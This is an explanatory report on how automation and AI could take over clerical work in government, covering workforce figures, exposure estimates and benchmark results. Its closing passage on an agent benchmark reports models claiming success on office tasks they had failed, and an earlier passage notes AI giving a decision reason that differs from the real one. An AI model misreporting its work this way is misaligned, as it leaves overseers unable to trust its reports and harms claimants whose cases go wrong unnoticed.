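# Automation of Clerical and Administrative Work in Government and Its Effect on Public Employment

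## Clerical work in government and the ways it can be automated

Clerical work is the office work of recording, checking, sorting, transferring and filing information, and answering standard enquiries. Governments need a great deal of it to process tax returns, licences and benefits. Much of it is part of case handling, which means taking a person's or firm's application, claim or return from receipt to decision. Computers took over parts of this work decades ago. Now that software can read documents and write text, it is again unclear how much of the rest needs people.

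### Who does the work

Public administration is the part of the public sector that makes rules, collects taxes and runs government programmes. The public sector is far larger because it also includes state schools, public hospitals and the armed forces. Official classifications do not fully separate the two. The North American industry classification, which workforceinnovation.ca's *Local, municipal and regional public administration* reproduces, counts municipal services that protect people and property as local administration, along with taxation and running local programmes.

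The United Kingdom's public sector employed 6.21 million people in June 2026, including 2.07 million in the National Health Service and 1.97 million in local government, according to *Public sector employment, UK* (2026) from the Office for National Statistics (ONS). The Civil Service, which staffs central departments and their agencies, employed 557,000. Police, teachers, health service staff and council officers are not civil servants, as the Institute for Government's *Civil service staff numbers* explains. The ONS also keeps a series for public administration as an industry. In DBnomics' copy, *Public sector employment time series*, last updated in March 2024, annual employment ranged from 1.0 to 1.3 million, which would be roughly a fifth of today's public sector.

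Only some civil servants are clerks. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Service Statistics* (2025) put 56.8% of civil servants in "operational delivery", a profession that includes prison staff as well as the people who pay benefits and issue driving licences. The two most junior grades, administrative assistant and administrative officer, made up 25.0%, but officials one grade higher also handle cases. Neither figure measures clerical work directly. As rough bounds, they suggest that between 140,000 and 310,000 civil servants do mainly clerical work.

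American figures are larger and harder to determine. State and local governments employed 20.3 million people in March 2025, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Annual Survey of Public Employment & Payroll Summary Report*. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) counts just over 2.0 million federal civilian employees, a third of whom work for the Department of War. The Census Bureau's *Annual Survey of Public Employment & Payroll* ranks schools, universities, hospitals and police highest among state and local functions, and financial administration well below them.

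The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) describes office and administrative support staff as people who prepare and organise documents, track products and give information to the public. BLS's *18.5 million office and administrative support jobs in May 2023* (2024) reports 961,360 such jobs in local government, excluding schools and hospitals. Percentages in BLS's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023* imply that local governments had about 5.5 million jobs in total, with the same exclusions, so office staff held about 17% of them. The same calculation for the federal government would be misleading because the category includes mail carriers. The category also included 150,190 clerks who decide who qualifies for public benefits, of whom 54,920 worked for states and 50,110 for local governments.

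### The tools

Rule-based automation is the oldest of the technologies. The software applies fixed, written conditions to structured data, which consists of values in named fields, such as a date of birth or a weekly wage. For example, the program pays the full pension rate if the applicant has reached pension age and has enough years of contributions. The same input always gives the same output, and an official can trace which condition produced it.

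Robotic process automation (RPA) is rule-based software that operates existing computer screens as a clerk would, opening a record in one system, copying a value and entering it in another. It suits offices whose old systems have no direct connection to each other, but it tends to break when someone redesigns a screen.

Document-reading software turns a scan or photograph into text, then sorts the document by type or picks out particular values. Kela, Finland's national social security institution, uses an AI platform to classify and process the papers people attach to benefit applications. The OECD's *Building an AI‑ready public workforce* reports that this saves an estimated 38 full-time equivalents (FTE) a year, or the working hours of 38 full-time employees.

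Generative AI produces text, code or images on request, and office assistants such as Microsoft's Copilot use it. It can handle wording that programmers did not anticipate, but it can also produce false statements in fluent prose. An AI agent is a generative AI system that uses software tools to carry out a series of steps, whereas a chat assistant gives a single reply. An agent with access to a benefit claim could open the file, read the attachments, look up the earnings record, run the benefit calculator and draft the letter.

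### One claim from receipt to appeal

*AI for bureaucratic productivity* (Straub, Hashem and colleagues, 2024) estimates that UK central government handles about a billion transactions with the public each year through some 400 services. It separates services that only give information, most of which already run without staff, from those in which an official has to make a decision and change a record. Of the 377 services it reviewed, 201 were of the second kind. An example is handling a claim for help with rent from a woman who has lost one of her two cleaning jobs.

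Benefit claims are easy to receive automatically when the applicant applies online. Software that applies fixed rules can reject a form with empty fields, number the claim and place it in a queue. If the applicant posts a bundle of papers, document-reading software can sort the payslips from the tenancy agreement. The usual obstacles are missing pages, blurred photographs and applicants who cannot manage the form. *Eligibility Interviewers, Government Programs*, the entry for benefit clerks in the US occupational database O*NET OnLine, lists helping people complete application forms among their tasks.

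The identity check uses rules to compare an applicant's name, date of birth and national number with a register. RPA can fetch the entry if the register is in a separate system, and document-reading software can take the details from a passport. The applicant passes if the details match exactly, but not if her surname changed on marriage or she has no passport.

Data entry has partly moved to the public, since online applicants type in details that a clerk once keyed. The remaining data entry comes from supporting documents. Document-reading software can take the wage from a standard payslip, and robotic process automation can copy it into an old benefit system. Generative AI can extend this to a handwritten note from an employer or a bank statement in an unfamiliar layout. If an applicant's payslip shows 20 hours a week and the tax authority's record shows 28, software can easily detect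 the difference, but the file may contain nothing to show which figure is right.

The eligibility test is mostly arithmetic on age, residence, income, savings and rent. Fixed rules do this better than generative AI, at lower cost and with the same result each time. They don't work where the law uses a term that can't be reduced to a data field. An official has to weigh the circumstances to decide, for example, whether two people live together as a couple or whether someone had good reason to leave a job.

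Every problem from the earlier steps becomes an exception, and at this stage the clerk starts telephoning people. Generative AI can summarise the file and draft a question to the employer, and an agent could send the question, wait for the answer and update the record. Neither helps much if the employer never replies, or if the claimant is frightened, confused or unable to explain what happened. O*NET OnLine rates the importance of interviewing applicants at 87 out of 100 and of checking their answers with employers and other references at 84, close to the 93 for computing and authorising payments.

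Once the facts of a case are established and the rules cover them, a program can issue the decision. Officials call the decision fully automated if no human examines the individual case. Some laws instead give the official discretion, the legal freedom to choose between outcomes. In such cases, generative AI can draft a recommendation with reasons, but the law may still require a person to decide.

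Agencies have long produced decision notices from templates, using rules to fill in the amount, the date and the right to appeal. Generative AI can put a notice into plainer words or another language and answer the claimant's follow-up questions. However, it may give a reason that differs from the real one, and the claimant will then base her appeal on the wrong reason. Filing is the easiest step to automate with fixed rules or robotic process automation (RPA), except for old paper files and people who appear in the records under two numbers.

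If a claimant appeals a decision, software can gather the papers, summarise them and rerun the calculation. But the same facts will give the same answer, and the claimant may be arguing that the facts were wrong or that the office misread the law. A person has to investigate those objections.

An agent built on current models could attempt nearly all of this sequence, so the obstacles come less from the software than from the records, the law and the applicant's situation, and they vary from case to case. Fixed rules alone may be enough to process a licence renewal from receipt to filing if the driver's name, address and health have not changed, but not if the driver declares a heart condition.

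American benefit clerks describe their job as this kind of mixture. In O*NET OnLine's survey, 72% said repeating the same tasks was extremely important to the job, and 73% said they made decisions every day that affected other people or their employer's money or reputation. The job was "not at all" automated according to 57% and "highly" automated according to 25%. They may disagree because their offices differ or because they have different ideas of what counts as automation, since working with computers has the highest score of any activity in the same profile.

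### Routine and non-routine tasks

Labour economists' standard way to sort such work comes from David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, who proposed in 2003 dividing jobs into tasks and classifying each task as routine or non-routine. A task is routine if someone could write it down as explicit rules, in which case a computer can take it over. Tasks that people do by judgement, or by a skill they cannot fully spell out, are non-routine, and a computer can at most assist with them. Straub and colleagues describe the resulting measure, in which an occupation's potential for automation rises with its share of routine tasks.

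A task is "routine" here if people can write rules for everything it involves, however dull or frequent it is. Reading letters from the public is dull and frequent, but it was non-routine in 2003 because nobody could write rules for everything a letter might contain. In the rent claim, the income calculation and the filing were routine, while the interview, the handwritten note and the conflict over working hours were not.

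Generative AI weakens the distinction because it can do tasks for which no one has written rules. A model learns from very large numbers of examples, so it can summarise a letter or explain a decision even though no programmer has specified how. Straub and colleagues accounted for this by using two measures. They scored their 201 decision-based services with an index of task content that follows the 2003 approach, then used a separate scoring guide to assess whether generative AI could help with 20 high-volume services chosen from those that scored low on the index.

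Whether a task has written rules still affects how an office can check its automation. Where written rules exist, an official can test a program against them and correct the rule that failed. A learned model has no such list of rules to inspect, so the office has to check samples of its output or every case. The staff time this takes affects whether the automation is worthwhile.

### Four questions that people run together

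People often use what software can do to predict how many government jobs will be lost. That prediction depends on four separate questions, and a "yes" to one does not settle the next.

Straub and colleagues estimate that 84% of complex, repetitive transactions in UK central government are highly automatable. The estimate covers only technical feasibility, not whether agencies have automated these transactions or should do so.

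Whether a task is worth automating depends on cost and volume. Straub and colleagues count 143 million complex transactions a year and calculate that saving one minute on each would free about 1,200 person-years of work. An office with 400 applications a year would save under seven hours at the same rate, which would hardly cover the cost of installing the software, let alone checking it. Services also change. Straub and colleagues found transaction volumes for only 118 of their 377 services, which they attribute to turnover, since many of the services had not existed a few years before. They conclude that agencies should automate general procedures, which outlast any one service; an identity check is an obvious candidate.

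The law may forbid what is both feasible and cheap, for instance by requiring an official to examine a refusal.

Kela's estimated 38 FTE consist of hours spread over many caseworkers, so saving those hours does not by itself eliminate anybody's job. The agency may use the time to shorten a queue or deal with harder cases. Managers who want fewer staff may choose not to replace people who leave (attrition), or may move staff to other posts with the same employer (redeployment). The OECD expected AI to free staff for more complex tasks. It described adoption in public administration as limited so far and called fears that AI would replace public employees "currently speculative".

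It is hard to tell how much of a fall in junior posts is due to automation. In *Civil Service Statistics*, written for the trade publication Civil Service World, Markson (2026) reported that the two most junior grades of the UK Civil Service shrank from 37.9% of staff in 2016 to 24.5% in 2026, while the Civil Service as a whole grew by more than a third. Markson quotes Jack Worlidge of the Institute for Government, who saw clear evidence of automation in some departments but named grade inflation as the major cause. Departments had promoted people earlier and advertised jobs at higher grades because pay had fallen behind prices.

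## Estimates of how much of the work could be automated

Most of the percentages that ministers, think tanks and newspapers quote about automation in government come from studies of task exposure, which estimate how far a technology could do a task or speed it up. A task can score equally high whether software took it over twenty years ago or no employer has thought of automating it. The index in *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, covers what current language models could plausibly assist with, whether or not workers or employers have adopted them.

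### How researchers make an exposure study

Researchers begin with a list of tasks, often taken from O*NET, the US database behind the profile of benefit clerks above, or from the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO), which the International Labour Organization (ILO) maintains. A person or an AI model then rates each task, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers average the ratings into a score for the whole job and choose a threshold above which they call the job highly exposed or automatable. They multiply by the number of people in such jobs to get a national figure, and again by salaries to get a figure in pounds.

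Each choice of method can change the estimate. In *Beyond Automation*, Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2025) had one AI model rate an economist's tasks twice, once from ISCO's list and once from O*NET's. The average scores were 0.74 and 0.65. Under a common threshold of 0.70, economists count as automatable on ISCO's list but not on O*NET's, although the rater and the technology were the same. The analysis in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) confirmed that scores also shift when researchers rate broad activities instead of single tasks.

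### Transactions in UK central government

Straub and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, estimated that 84% of complex transactions in UK central government are highly automatable. They studied services rather than occupations, taking 377 from a list that civil servants maintain. These services handle an estimated 965 million transactions a year, of which more than 600 million are checks on whether a vehicle is taxed. The 84% refers only to the 143 million transactions in the 201 services that need an official's decision.

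Some of these volumes are old, because the government's public record of them stops in 2017. When Straub and colleagues found no count for a service, they predicted its volume from the number of visits to its web page. These predictions make up only 99 million of the 965 million, so errors in them have little effect on the total.

To work out what officials do in each service, at least one of the researchers read its web page, followed the application as a member of the public would and inferred the work on the government's side. They described that work with task statements from ISCO, using 7.1 per service on average. The commonest were recording and filing information and verifying that it was accurate. They then classed each task as routine or non-routine, in the sense economists have used since 2003, and calculated an index:

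index = (routine tasks − non-routine tasks) ÷ all tasks

This measure runs from −1 (no tasks are routine) to 1 (all tasks are routine). Straub and colleagues rescaled it to run from 0 to 1, which amounts to adding 1 and halving the result.

Suppose a licence application involves eight tasks. Six are routine: logging the form, checking that it is complete, matching the name with a register, calculating the fee, updating the record and filing the papers. The other two, interviewing the applicant and judging whether an old conviction matters, are non-routine. The index is (6 − 2) ÷ 8 = 0.5, which rescales to (0.5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.75. The rescaled index always equals the share of tasks that are routine, here six out of eight. Straub and colleagues took 0.75 from earlier research as the threshold for a highly automatable service, so this service just qualifies.

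If matching the name often means telephoning the applicant, a researcher might class that task as non-routine, and the score would fall from 0.75 to 0.625, too low to qualify. The index also weights every task equally, because Straub and colleagues had no data on how long each one takes. If the six routine tasks take ten minutes in total and the other two take fifty, software could do three quarters of the tasks but save only a sixth of the time.

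Of the 201 services, 149 reached the threshold, and 66 consisted entirely of routine tasks. Those 149 services handle 84% of the transactions, or about 120 million a year. All 20 services run by the two driving agencies reached the threshold. Benefits, childcare and national security were among the lowest-scoring topics, and appeals against visa decisions were among the lowest-scoring services.

The 84% figure means that most transactions belong to services made up largely of routine tasks. It is not a share of working hours or jobs, and a licence renewal that no official sees counts towards it as much as one that a clerk types in by hand. The figure also has less to do with AI than the study's title suggests, because the index is based on a theory about what programmers can write down as rules.

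Straub and colleagues separately rated the potential of generative AI in 20 lower-scoring services. They rated it medium for 14 and high for one, which registers landlords' exemptions from energy-efficiency rules. "Potential" here could mean either helping staff or replacing them.

The study's estimate of 1,200 person-years is based on saving one minute on each of the 120 million transactions above the threshold. This would save about 2 million hours a year, and a full-time employee in Britain works about 1,690 hours a year (36.4 hours a week for 46.5 weeks). The study's abstract applies the 1,200 figure to all 143 million complex transactions, but the same calculation for those gives about 1,400. Both figures are small relative to a Civil Service of about 500,000 people, of which 1,200 is 0.24%. Saving ten minutes per transaction would free 12,000 person-years, or 2.4%.

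The one-minute figure is only an illustration, because nobody timed the transactions. The data also cover only new applications. They include about 444,000 new claims a year for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, but none of the work on almost 1.4 million existing claims.

### Civil Service job adverts

Ledingham and colleagues, most of whom work for the UK's Government Digital Service, studied how exposure to automation differs between jobs that look alike in an occupational database. They used Anthropic's AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to extract 1.54 million tasks from 193,497 job adverts, which 37 departments and agencies had posted between January 2019 and December 2024. The model also scored each task from 0 to 1 for its potential automation "with GPT technology". About 30% of the tasks scored 0.7 or more, the study's threshold for high exposure.

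Job adverts rarely state how long each task takes, so Ledingham and colleagues assumed that employers list the main duties first, and gave each task three quarters of the time of the one above it. One advert, for a job in visa processing, lists six tasks. The model gave exposure scores of 0.8 to processing visit visas and 0.9 to remote printing, which take up 30% and 23% of the week under the formula. Complex visa decisions scored 0.6, and three tasks related to improving services and managing change scored 0.4 or less. High-exposure tasks therefore make up 53% of the job.

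Ledingham and colleagues then applied a second threshold to the whole job. If high-exposure tasks filled at least 80% of the employee's time, they assumed the post could be cut and counted the entire salary as a cost reduction. Below 80%, they assumed the employee would stay and counted only the value of the freed time, as a productivity gain. The visa job, with a salary of £38,680, falls below the threshold and yields a productivity gain of about £20,500. With a threshold of 50%, it would have yielded a cost reduction of £38,680 and one fewer civil servant.

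Across the whole Civil Service, 34,182 full-time jobs count as automatable at the 80% threshold. These jobs make up 6.7% of the total and have combined salaries of £1.1 billion a year. In another 392,065 jobs, AI would free 5.2 million hours a week, worth £5.2 billion a year. The remaining 89,901 jobs have no high-exposure tasks. The result is very sensitive to the threshold. At 30% or less, the cost reductions exceed £10 billion, or half the salary bill, although Ledingham and colleagues consider a threshold that low unrealistic.

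The study's other well-known figure, that about 18% of jobs could be fully automated, comes from a different calculation than the £1.1 billion, so the two can't be combined. Ledingham and colleagues sorted the adverts into four groups by the average score of the tasks in each job and how much those scores varied. The most exposed group, with an average score of 0.70 and little variation, contains 17.7% of the adverts. Under the 80% test, the same scores make only 7,779 adverts, or 4%, "fully automatable".

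The adverts are also a skewed sample of Civil Service jobs. Administrative assistants and administrative officers hold 23% of the jobs but appear in 11% of the adverts. The middle grades, higher and senior executive officers, hold 30% of the jobs and appear in 47% of the adverts. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, employs 16% of civil servants but posted 3% of the adverts. Junior jobs involve more record-keeping and administrative support, which the model scored highly, so estimates based on the adverts understate the Civil Service's exposure.

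Ledingham and colleagues gave more weight to departments, grades and professions that were underrepresented in the adverts when calculating national totals. This helps explain why the share of jobs that pass the 80% test rises from 4% of adverts to 6.7% of the workforce. The 18% figure comes from the unweighted sample, so the equivalent for the workforce is probably higher. No correction can account for tasks missing from the adverts. Because adverts are meant to attract applicants, Ledingham and colleagues suspect that employers leave out the duller administrative duties, which would also make exposure look too low.

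The £5.2 billion is harder to interpret than the £1.1 billion. At 37 hours a week, 5.2 million hours is the working time of about 140,000 people, and the £5.2 billion is roughly what the government pays them for it. The public gains that amount only if staff use the freed time for equally valuable work. The formula does not deduct the cost of software licences or the time staff spend checking the output. Ledingham and colleagues used the AI model to choose which remaining task each employee should spend the freed time on. For the lowest-paid tenth, the most common choices were risk management, administrative support and records management. Much of the time would go back into the kinds of work the model had rated as highly exposed.

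### Estimates by grade, sector and occupation

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which includes the Government Digital Service, also produced the estimate of 62% for administrative assistants. Think Digital Partners' *All civil servants to get AI training* (2025) reported that POLITICO had obtained the department's figures under freedom of information law. They estimate the share of each grade's time spent on routine tasks that AI could take over. Government Transformation's *Government estimates AI could do 62% of administrative assistant's work* gives 48% for executive officers and zero for the senior civil service. Both articles give 43% for senior executive officers and 23% for higher executive officers. Higher executive officers are the more junior of the two, so someone may have swapped the figures.

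DSIT had not published its method when these reports appeared, so outsiders could not tell how it had defined a routine task or whether it had excluded work that software already did. The 62% is a share of time in the lowest grade, while the 6.7% in the study of adverts is the share of all jobs that pass a strict test, so the two figures don't contradict each other. The nearest equivalent to the 62% in Ledingham and colleagues' results is 48%, the median share of time that AI would free in the lowest-paid tenth of the jobs they would keep.

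The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, estimated a much larger saving in *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* (2024). It found that AI could partly automate more than 40% of public-sector tasks. Because those tasks would be only partly automated, the estimated saving is a fifth of working time. The estimate covers nearly 6 million workers, including nurses and teachers, and a range of equipment that includes advanced robots.

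The institute then assumed that doctors, nurses, care workers and some teachers would use the time saved to work less unpaid overtime. That left a saving of about a sixth of working time, worth £41 billion a year in wages if the government cut staff to match, or £37 billion after running costs. Dunton (2024) reported in *Blair pushes potential for AI to reduce public sector workforce costs* that these cuts would mean the loss of about 1.15 million jobs over two decades.

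A later Alan Turing Institute study estimated that generative AI could support activities that take up 41% of public-sector working time. This figure is similar to the earlier one but measures something different. BABL AI's *Report Finds Generative AI Could Support 41% of Public Sector Work* gives 38% for frontline workers and 47% for other workers, including most administrative staff.

The ILO's index covers occupations worldwide, in both public and private employment. Harrington writes in *What ILO's Global Index tells us about GenAI and jobs* that the 2025 version draws on nearly 30,000 tasks and more than 50,000 human assessments. Clerical occupations score highest, though many of their scores are moderate. *ILO Working Paper*, a note from the European University Institute, lists scores of 0.54 for administrative and executive secretaries, 0.55 for economists and 0.36 for lawyers.

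The ILO sorts exposed occupations into four levels of exposure, and secretaries are in the second-highest. Gmyrek and Berg (2025) estimate that one in four workers worldwide is in an occupation with some exposure, and that 3.3% are in the highest level. In high-income countries, the share with some exposure rises to 34%. Gmyrek and Berg expect most of these jobs to change rather than disappear, because nearly all include tasks that need a person.

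In *Adoption Ready?*, Dobbs, Li and colleagues (2025) combined two scores for each occupation. Exposure is the likelihood that workers will have to deal with AI in their daily work. Complementarity is the likelihood that AI will then assist them instead of replacing what they do. Using the 2021 census, Dobbs and colleagues found that 74% of 1.1 million Canadian public servants worked in highly exposed occupations, compared with 56% of all Canadian workers.

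High exposure with low complementarity, the more worrying combination for staff, applied to 49% of public servants and 29% of all workers. The share was 58% in the federal government, which employs many administrative assistants, auditors and accountants, and 31% in municipalities, which employ more firefighters, police officers and landscapers. These shares count every worker in an affected occupation, even if many of its tasks would remain, so the 58% is not an estimate of how much federal work software could do.

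### When an AI model does the rating

The Tony Blair Institute's estimate drew criticism because its researchers used ChatGPT to help make it. According to PC Gamer's *AI predicts that AI job automation is beneficial*, they took descriptions of nearly 1,000 US occupations from O*NET and had a version of ChatGPT, rather than human experts, judge which tasks AI could perform. One expert in the story compared this to shaking a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy. A column in the Taipei Times (2024) called ChatGPT a "dubious source" for the 40% figure.

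The institute complained that this oversimplified its research. PC Gamer changed its headline to *The Tony Blair Institute 'did not simply ask ChatGPT for the results'* (2024), adding that the institute had trained its own version. That answers the charge of carelessness but not the main objection, which is that a language model rates a task without attempting it. Its rating is a plausible number based on what people have written about AI and about the job, and if those writers were too hopeful, the number may be too high.

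The objection applies equally to Ledingham and colleagues, who did test their ratings by asking four AI experts to score 100 of the tasks. The model and the experts ranked the tasks fairly similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 would be the same order, but the model tended to give higher scores. The experts also disagreed with one another. Their score on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.53, and researchers usually look for at least 0.67.

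Ledingham and colleagues concluded that an AI model may be the more consistent rater, but such a rater can still consistently score tasks too high, and a fixed threshold magnifies the error. The model usually gave scores in steps of 0.1. If its scores were all one step too high, every task it scored 0.7 should have fallen below the threshold, and the savings from those tasks should not have been counted.

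Other researchers have tried to show how much these estimates depend on the rater. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) built a British exposure index nine times, once with each rater, and reported every result for all nine. In *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), a new scoring method changed 535 task ratings in an older benchmark from "directly exposed" to unexposed. It also changed 3,149 ratings to unexposed for tasks that the benchmark had rated as exposed if AI had additional tools. Some of the older ratings were obvious mistakes, such as classing a telephone operator watching the signal lights on a switchboard as directly exposed, and a lawyer presenting a case to a jury as exposed with additional tools.

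A study's ranking of tasks is therefore more trustworthy than its percentages. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of exposure measures, found that office and administrative support had notable exposure whether the measure was based on patents, the general abilities of AI or the abilities of language models in particular. It is less certain whether clerks are more exposed than professionals. The nine-rater index puts higher managers and professionals at the 69th percentile of exposure and the group that includes clerical workers at the 65th. But Ledingham and colleagues found that senior civil servants were much less exposed than junior ones, perhaps because adverts for senior posts stress leadership and dealing with other organisations.

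Other estimates are based on what people already use AI for. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* averages scores based on the use of Claude and of ChatGPT. This avoids asking a model to predict its own abilities, but chatbot use may be a poor guide to work in government offices, where rules on personal data can keep staff from pasting in a claimant's file.

### Why the figures differ

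| Estimate | Unit counted | Rater | Technology assumed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straub and colleagues | Transactions | The researchers | Mainly fixed rules | 84% highly automatable |
| Ledingham and colleagues | Jobs, from adverts | AI model | Generative AI | 18% of adverts, or 6.7% of jobs on a stricter test |
| DSIT, in Government Transformation | Time of administrative assistants | Unpublished | AI | 62% routine |
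| Tony Blair Institute | Tasks, whole public sector | AI model | AI software, sensors and robots | Over 40% partly automatable |
| Gmyrek and Berg | Workers, by occupation | People and AI models | Generative AI | 3.3% of world employment in top category |
| Dobbs and colleagues | Public servants, by occupation | Formula based on AI progress | Ten AI applications | 49% highly exposed with low complementarity |

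Much of the difference between the estimates comes from what they count. Estimates based on transactions are high because a few simple services handle enormous numbers of them, while estimates based on whole jobs are low because most jobs include something that software can't do. Some of the estimates are closer when expressed as shares of working time. The hours in Ledingham and colleagues' 34,182 automatable jobs, plus the 5.2 million hours freed in the other jobs, come to about a third of all Civil Service hours. The Tony Blair Institute's figure is a fifth, for a workforce with far more nurses and teachers. Straub and colleagues' 84% can't be converted to working time because they did not know how long the transactions took.

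The estimates also depend on the technology they assume, which is changing quickly. Straub and colleagues' index would have given nearly the same result twenty years ago. Dobbs and colleagues' ten applications range from reading comprehension and speech recognition to playing video games. The study of adverts used a model from October 2024 to do the rating. Ratings that assume a chat assistant probably understate what AI agents can now do.

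Even if estimates of exposure agreed, the number of jobs lost would still depend on how employers use AI. *Up to 8 million UK jobs at risk from AI*, from the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, models a second wave of AI adoption across the whole British economy. Job losses in its scenarios range from none, if employers use AI only to assist staff, to 7.9 million, if they replace everyone in the jobs at risk.

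### What the scores leave out

None of these studies measured how much of the work software already does, so their estimates of potential savings are probably too high. Simple, high-volume services score highest, but agencies also had most reason to automate those first. Job adverts present the same problem, because "maintaining case records" could mean typing in every entry or only correcting the few that the system has rejected.

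Exposure scores also don't measure how often software makes mistakes. A score of 0.8 for checking claims does not mean that software gets 80% of them right. In an office that decides 100,000 claims a year, software that is right 98% of the time would get 2,000 wrong. The consequences depend on whether the mistakes are overpayments or refusals, how soon anyone notices, and how many staff the office keeps to look for them.

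Exceptions cause a similar difficulty, because raters score the usual version of a task. Suppose that verifying an applicant's income takes two minutes in nine claims out of ten and an hour in the tenth, because the employer has closed down or the payslips conflict. Software that handles the nine easy claims does 90% of the verifications but saves only 18 of the 78 minutes that the ten claims take, or 23% of the time.

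Most of the estimates also exclude the cost of introducing the software, though the Tony Blair Institute allowed for technology, training and redundancy payments. The chair of the House of Commons Committee of Public Accounts asked the Cabinet Office, in the letter *AI efficiencies* (2026), whether the government's own estimates of time saved included licences, training, maintenance and cyber security. The chair also asked which tasks the government had analysed and which it had left out.

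The task lists leave out legal requirements, so "determining eligibility for benefits" gets the same score whether or not the law requires an official to examine every refusal.

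## Tests and trials of AI on administrative tasks

Exposure studies rate tasks without testing the software on them. Other researchers have given AI models realistic office tasks and marked the results, or have given AI tools to office workers to see whether they work faster or better. A capability test shows how good a model's output is when the tester supplies everything the task needs. A randomised experiment gives the tool to randomly chosen people and compares them with the rest, so it can show how much difference the tool makes. In a pilot, staff use the tool in their ordinary jobs and then answer questions about it. Pilots are good evidence of whether staff use and like a tool, but weak evidence of how much time it saves.

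### AI output compared with professionals' work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known capability test of office work. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience drew the tasks from their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with files attached, and a finished product such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. A model receives the same request and files and produces its own version. Other professionals in the occupation then compare the two products without being told which is which. Each comparison takes over an hour on average.

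Government is one of the nine sectors. Its five occupations are administrative services managers, compliance officers, social workers for children and families, recreation workers, and supervisors of police officers. OpenAI chose the mainly digital occupations with the largest total pay in each sector, which favours managers and professionals and leaves out the workers who decide benefit claims or process tax returns. Medical secretaries, listed under health care, are probably the closest match to a government clerk. On the government tasks, the strongest models of 2025 nearly matched the professionals.

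On the 220 tasks that people graded, the best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional 47.6% of the time. Scores have since risen quickly. According to OpenAI's own figures, listed on the technology site DevStyleR, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professional in 70.9% of comparisons and GPT-5.4 in 83.0%.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has the newest models do the GDPval tasks with access to the web and a command line, then compares their products with one another. *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reports the results as Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. The gap between two ratings gives the expected share of wins. In late 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856, but these differences are well within the margin of error of about 26 points. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is rated 1600, so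 the leader should win about 82% of comparisons with it. No professional has a rating, so the scale can't show whether the leading models do better than a person, or by how much.

A high win rate saves less time than one might expect, because someone has to check the work. Patwardhan and colleagues modelled a professional who tries the AI model once, reviews the result and does the task from scratch if the result isn't good enough:

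expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × time to do the task unaided

An average task took a professional 404 minutes, and reviewing a model's version took 109. GPT-5 finished in about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%. A professional who tried GPT-5 first, reviewed its work and redid the task in the other 61% of cases would therefore take an average of 4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404), or about 360 minutes. That is only 1.12 times as fast as working alone, although GPT-5 itself was 90 times as fast as the professional.

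The professional would finish 2.2 times as fast with GPT-5.4's 83% in the formula and the other numbers unchanged. Even a model that never lost would raise this only to 3.6, because the 109 minutes of review would remain. The savings may be smaller still in clerical work. To check that software has copied the right wage from a payslip, a clerk has to find the figure and compare it with the field on the screen, which is most of the work of typing it in. Large savings depend on leaving most cases unchecked, and an office can do that safely only if it knows how often the software is wrong.

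GDPval offers a little evidence on serious mistakes. Patwardhan and colleagues asked more professionals to rate the GPT-5 work that had lost to a human's version. The most common rating was usable but weaker than the human's. About 26% of ratings were "bad", meaning unfit for use, and about 3% were "catastrophic", for faults such as insulting a customer or recommending fraud. Since GPT-5 lost at most 61% of comparisons, less than 2% of its work was catastrophic. That rate is tolerable if a consultant reads every page before sending it, but too high for an agency that posts decisions automatically.

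The test also leaves out much of what makes a benefit claim difficult. It excludes tasks that require personal data, an organisation's own software or conversations with other people. The requests state what the professional wants and where to find the information, whereas a clerk often has to work that out from an incomplete file. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the requests to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. However, models did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and most clerical tasks take minutes.

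### Computer use and multi-step office work

An agent that processes claims without a clerk has to operate the office's systems as well as write good letters. OSWorld-Verified tests how well agents operate a simulated desktop computer by reading the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. DevStyleR reports a human success rate of 72.4%, compared with 47.3% for GPT-5.2 and 75.0% for GPT-5.4. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 85.0%, according to R&D World (2026).

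Unlike robotic process automation, such agents read the screen afresh each time, so they may still work when a form is redesigned. However, they are slow on long tasks. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement from September 2026, reports that the model scored 72.6% on the offline part of OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of the test, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

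The OSWorld 2.0 scores include partial credit for unfinished tasks. That is a generous standard for office work, because a claimant still doesn't get paid if the agent updates her address but fails to enter her new bank details.

AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, tests whether an AI agent can carry out a whole workflow across several office applications. For the main score, Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* counts a task as failed if any one check fails. In one example, the agent has to tell the right sales team about a new contract. It fails if it also notifies a team it found through an outdated record, another customer with a similar name, or a general fallback address. Government clerks deal with the same problem when two claimants share a name or an old record was never closed. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%, Claude Fable 5.1 31.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 18.1%.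 OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents a newer version of GPT-6 Astra.

Zapier considers the most striking failure to be a model reporting success when it has failed. For a benefit office, these false reports matter more than the score. An agent that cannot complete six claims out of ten still saves work on the other four if it stops and asks for help with the six, but if it marks all ten as complete, the office has to find the six bad ones.

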